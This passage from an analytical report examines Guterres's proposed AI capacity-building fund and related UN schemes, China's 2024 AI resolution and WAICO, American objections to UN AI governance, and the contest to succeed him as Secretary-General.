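The money would be more substantial for the recipients, though still small. The UN classes 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states. As an illustration, splitting $3 billion equally among them would give each about $33 million, or roughly $8 million a year over four years. Half of that annual sum would employ about 80 specialists at $50,000 a year, which could transform a ministry that has none. It would not pay for much model-building, since the advisory body knew of one company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run. An equal split would also give very different amounts per person, from about $3,000 in Tuvalu to 25 cents in Ethiopia.

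The fund would probably divide its money differently. If it started with 30 countries, it could give each $100 million, but the other 62 would have to wait for more donations. Either way, the grants could do little about electricity and internet access, which the advisers thought poorer countries needed to build any AI capacity.

### The platform and the network

Guterres made two other proposals that need less money. One is a platform where organisations that already finance AI capacity-building would coordinate their work. Funders would meet every quarter to compare plans, agree on common goals and measures of success, and look for projects to finance together, but the platform itself would not hand out money. The other, a related scheme, would match donations in kind, such as computing credits or training courses, with countries that asked for them.

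The other is a network of national AI centres, which is further along than the fund. UN News reported that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by July 2026. The advisory body wanted at least one or two centres in every region. The centres would lend trainers, compute and data to researchers elsewhere, and offer fellowships and places to test new tools. The fund would channel some of its money through them.

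The network has probably advanced faster because governments can join at little cost by nominating a centre they already fund. A nomination is therefore weak evidence of how much computing time the centre will give a researcher in Niger, and the poorest countries are the least likely to have a centre to nominate.

### Objections and replies

The most immediate doubt is whether voluntary contributions will come. Guterres's main reply is that public investment in AI capacity would benefit donors too, because neglected regions "will become new markets for innovation, services and growth". That is a fair reason for rich countries to act together, but a weaker one for any single country to contribute, since a country that gives nothing can still sell to the markets that other donors have paid to develop. The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries run jointly, called for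 multilateral commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" in *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), but its members are mostly the countries that need the money.

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). The pledge equals the low end of Guterres's range, but there is no sign that any of the money will go through a UN fund. A foundation with its own staff and partners has little reason to let a committee make its decisions.

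Guterres acknowledges that AI funds may compete, duplicate one another's work and pile up pilot projects that nobody expands. He offers the platform as the remedy, and he has a decent argument for adding a fund as well. In early 2025 an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund. Even if that fund reached every country in Africa, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent announcements. Existing UN funds have little AI expertise and cannot always pay governments directly. He also notes that several of the big announcements had no identified source of money, and his own proposal now has the same problem.

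His argument about new markets also supports a more critical reading of the fund, that it would create customers for companies that already have too much power. The cheapest route he recommends for the poorest countries is a little local computing supplemented by cloud services, and much of the cloud spending would probably go to the same few providers. He also suggests that companies could offer services below market rates in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent. His partial answer is to favour open models and local skills. A government with its own engineers and data can compare suppliers and leave a bad one, which helps even if it keeps buying from American or Chinese firms. The fund could protect that choice by refusing to pay for systems that lock a country in to one supplier, but his report contains no such rule.

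The fund would also do almost nothing to reduce the concentration of power among the leading AI companies. The advisers hoped that wider access to the infrastructure for building and testing models would help, but $3 billion is far too little to create rivals to those companies, and Guterres's version focuses more on basic capacity. The co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue stressed going beyond access to help countries "develop, shape and govern AI", according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The fund could begin to help with governing. It seems worth having as a fairly cheap way to help countries that the market neglects, but Guterres would need other measures to deal with the companies he warns about.

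### The next Secretary-General

Guterres has very little time left to raise the money, and nobody yet knows who will take over on 1 January 2027. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says he is leaving at a critical moment for global AI governance. To succeed him, a candidate needs at least nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). After ten informal ballots, no candidate has met both conditions.

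Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led the ballot on 30 November with eleven votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight votes in favour and only one permanent member against her. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana also had eight, with two permanent members against. None of the three appears to have said publicly whether she would continue with the fund.

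ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports speculation among diplomats that one of Guterres's under-secretaries-general might run the UN as a caretaker if the Security Council remains deadlocked. American funding cuts have already hit the UN hard, and a caretaker would be poorly placed to ask governments for another $3 billion.

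## Why did he back China's 2024 resolution, and how have the major powers responded?

Guterres needs governments to promote AI capacity-building. China did so in 2024 when it led work on General Assembly resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July. Guterres had no vote, and his public statements supporting the resolution seem to date from after its adoption.

### The two resolutions of 2024

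The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) resolves to narrow the AI divide. It encourages rich countries, and developing countries with something to offer, to train workers, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so nobody has to hand over technology against their will. It also seeks more finance for poorer countries, but names no sum, sets no deadline and creates no fund.

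The Assembly asked Guterres only to report at its 2025–26 session on the challenges developing countries face in building AI capacity, and to recommend remedies. He had to do this "within existing resources". His proposed fund is based on a separate request in the Global Digital Compact.

The resolution doesn't cover military AI, and it contains very little about the concentration of power. It encourages member states to enable fair competition in the AI market but doesn't mention how much of that market a few companies control. Of Guterres's three complaints, it mostly addresses access, and it gives some support to poor countries having a voice in international forums.

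China and 27 other countries, all from Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Caribbean, proposed the draft. By the time the UN General Assembly adopted it, more than 140 countries were sponsors. The Assembly's list of sponsors includes the United States, Britain and most of Europe, but not India or Mexico. No country asked for a vote, so the resolution passed by consensus, and a government with doubts could stay silent.

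The United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265, which also passed without a vote, on 21 March 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) likewise resolves to bridge the AI divide and calls for finance and technology transfer to developing countries. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that American diplomats took comments from 120 countries, and that developing countries secured language on threats to jobs and on the need for electricity and broadband.

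The main difference is in the safeguards. The American draft lists many, including testing systems before deployment, letting outsiders report flaws, protecting personal data and labelling AI-generated content. It also calls for an end to the use of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. China's resolution affirms human rights in general terms and includes a promise to counter algorithmic bias, but it omits most of the specific measures and does not contain the word "privacy".

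China's text calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase with an obvious use in its dispute with Washington. On the day of adoption, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips, and said such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

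Each power nevertheless sponsored the other's text. China was not among the 55 countries first listed as sponsors of the American draft on 11 March, but it joined at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). The United States sponsored the Chinese text in July. Nate Evans, a spokesman for its UN mission, told the Associated Press that negotiators had shaped that text to "further the vision and approach the US set out in March". Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were among the first sponsors of both, which suggests that at least some African governments saw no need to choose between them.

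Bloomberg called China's resolution "largely symbolic", while Razdan, in the *South China Morning Post*, called it a diplomatic win for Beijing. Both seem right, since the resolution was not binding but left China leading a cause that most of the world supports.

### What Guterres said, and what each side gained

Guterres gave his AI speech in Shanghai on 3 September 2024, two days before he met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, according to the United Nations' *Activities of the Secretary-General in China, 2-5 September*. He was speaking at a workshop on AI capacity-building that China and the UN hosted together. He said that AI capacities were in the hands of "a handful of powerful companies – and even fewer countries", as UN Geneva's *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024) reported.

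The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization also reports that he mentioned the Assembly's adoption of China's proposal. This is his hosts' paraphrase, and neither UN summary includes it. His clearest endorsement came almost two years later, again in Shanghai, when he credited China with having "helped advance" the first Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building.

Guterres had good reasons to welcome the resolution. It gave him a formal request to work on the subject and a rich government with an interest in the result. It also put more than 140 countries on record as sponsors of a text recognising that the UN has "an important role to play" in AI capacity-building. The sponsors included the United States, which soon began arguing that much of the UN's AI work exceeded its mandate.

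China gained standing among developing countries, and probably customers too, since an official who learns to use AI on Chinese tools at a Chinese workshop is more likely to recommend a Chinese supplier back home. The commercial motive is an inference. The reasons Fu gave were the widening gap between North and South and China's wish to see the UN at the centre of AI governance. These motives are compatible, and a country that gets useful training may not care much which mattered more to China.

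### From a resolution to an organisation

On 25 September 2024 China hosted a meeting with Zambia at UN headquarters to put the resolution into practice, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024) records. There it announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, which the state newspaper Global Times says grew out of the resolution and the Shanghai workshop. In Wang (2024), *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, the foreign minister greeted Guterres's deputy, Amina Mohammed, among others. That December China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal caucus of delegations that support the cause. In October 2025 officials from more than 20 countries attended another workshop in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

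The largest step was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the ceremony. WAICO will be based in Shanghai and is independent of the UN, though its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Xi said China was answering "the call of the Global South", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

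Only 29 countries signed, about a fifth of the number that had sponsored the resolution, though more may join later. Joining an organisation based in China commits a government to more than sponsoring a resolution does, and it may annoy the United States.

WAICO is also somewhat at odds with China's own position. Xinhua reported that ten days before the signing, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the UN's Global Dialogue that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. But WAICO's aims include global governance as well as cooperation. If its members start agreeing standards there, the UN could be left to ratify decisions made in Shanghai, or be ignored. If WAICO limits itself to training and shared equipment, it could do some of the work that Guterres has failed to find money for.

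Guterres did not raise the problem in public. Opening the World AI Conference the next day, he called Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" and described WAICO as "its natural development", according to the text in Guterres's *Secretary-General* (2026). He also called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" and cited the country's rules on renewable power for data centres as an example for other governments.

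He asked for three things in that speech. The first was capacity for developing countries, including models they could adapt and computing power they could afford. The second was shared safety tests, which he had also called for in Geneva, because "systems that cross borders need standards that cross borders". The third was for every major AI company to disclose its environmental footprint and run its systems on renewable energy by 2030. He told his hosts that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not be left to govern AI, but he did not say that China is one of those countries. He gave one short sentence to human rights and another to keeping humans in control of life-and-death decisions. He did not mention surveillance or censorship.

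### Why the United States objects

American policy changed after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The next month, the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China and India did sign. Vice President J.D. Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government objected that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

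The Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, without a vote. A month later Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN meeting that his government rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. He repeated the message in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Guterres had said there that morning that the Panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to AFP (2026).

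Eight days earlier, the United States had forced a vote on the Panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member. Another 72 countries did not vote, so the result is better evidence of the United States' isolation than of other countries' enthusiasm.

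One of several American arguments is about innovation. Kratsios said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that policy built around speculative risks entrenches the leading companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He thought the Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". His argument has some merit, since a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than a start-up in Nairobi can. But neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can impose costs on anyone.

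Another argument is that governing AI is not the UN's job. The American delegate Lauren Lovelace said that it was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026), and her government wanted the organisation to stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. "Dictate" overstates the role of a panel that only assesses evidence. Spain's representative replied that AI creates an interdependence requiring rules "that no State can build by itself".

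The American worry looks more reasonable as a worry about where these bodies might lead. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months later, in Bridgetown, Guterres asked states to negotiate a common framework for managing AI risk. Guterres would call that coordination, but it moves in the direction Kratsios warned about.

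Another concern is China's influence. Lovelace said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the Panel was chosen. Guterres answered that he had picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by two UN agencies and the UN's own technology office. The review was not fully independent, because that office is part of the Secretariat he runs. The resulting membership is harder to fault, since it includes two Chinese and two Americans. Britain's representative sensibly suggested, as a safeguard, that the members publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

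Fear of Chinese influence is also an odd reason for the United States to stay out of the UN's work on AI. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes a complaint that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States could try to outargue China in UN bodies, but according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, it has chosen to minimise their role instead. Ending the UN's work on AI would deny China a platform, but that work is continuing, so American absence probably leaves China with more influence there.

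The United States is willing to cooperate in other ways. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks and deepfakes, though he was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". The United States has since reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. For Guterres the deal is good for safety, but the two leading powers made it without giving the other 191 UN members a say.

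### Does he favour China?

American officials have accused international bodies, rather than Guterres personally, of being influenced by China, but his Shanghai speech leaves him open to the same charge. In a few minutes he praised Xi's initiative, China's open models and its energy rules, and he criticised nothing that China in particular had done. The strongest evidence for the charge is probably his attendance at the WAICO ceremony, which lent the UN's prestige to an organisation outside the UN that most countries had not yet joined.

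His statements elsewhere suggest the opposite. When he said in Bridgetown that two countries could turn AI into weapons, he must have meant the United States and China. His complaint that a few countries hold most of AI's power also applies to both, and he has made it in China. The common tests he wants would apply to both Chinese and American models.

Some of the imbalance in his praise follows from what the two governments have done. China supported the Compact, nominated a centre for his capacity-building network and calls the UN the main channel. The United States voted against the Panel and rejects the whole enterprise. Guterres needs sponsors, so he thanks the ones he has. American funding cuts also give him good reason to stay on terms with Washington, and when it objected to the Panel, he defended how he chose the members and did not attack the United States. He seems to be partial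 to whoever supports the UN, which at present makes him kinder to China than its record on surveillance and censorship deserves.

### How developing countries see the two offers

The American government agrees that there is an AI divide. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that developing countries were "falling behind developed economies at a fundamental inflection point", and he blamed a lack of finance and technical skill, much as Guterres does. His solution is for them to buy American systems. The United States has started AI programmes at its export and development lenders to help poorer countries import these systems, and a Tech Prosperity Corps will send volunteers to help run them. Kratsios promised that buyers would own what American companies built.

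Both powers present their offers as a way to protect sovereignty, though neither framing addresses how easily a government could switch suppliers later. Jia told the Geneva meeting that countries have a right to choose their own AI products without being forced to take sides. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Helberg prefers "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs rather than to rebuild every layer of the technology at home.

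Developing countries have mostly avoided picking a side. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, regretted that the United States had called a vote on the Panel and asked for rules that guarantee these countries' "fair inclusion". Mexico also regretted the vote, although it had not sponsored China's resolution, so a country that holds back from a Chinese text may still support the UN. The South Centre (2024) read that resolution as an effort to make AI development "ethical, equitable, and beneficial to all", though its missing safeguards suggest a less generous reading.

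Kanni Wignaraja, who directs the UN Development Programme's work in Asia and the Pacific, made a criticism that applies to both offers. AI monitoring has helped Kiribati recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing, and Tonga is introducing AI tools so that people can deal with the government in their own language. According to *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026), she called these "real wins", but "within a system the Pacific did not design". She wants Pacific countries to help write the rules while they are still open. Neither an American loan nor a Chinese training course would let them do that. WAICO might give its members some say, but China drew up the plan for it and will host it.
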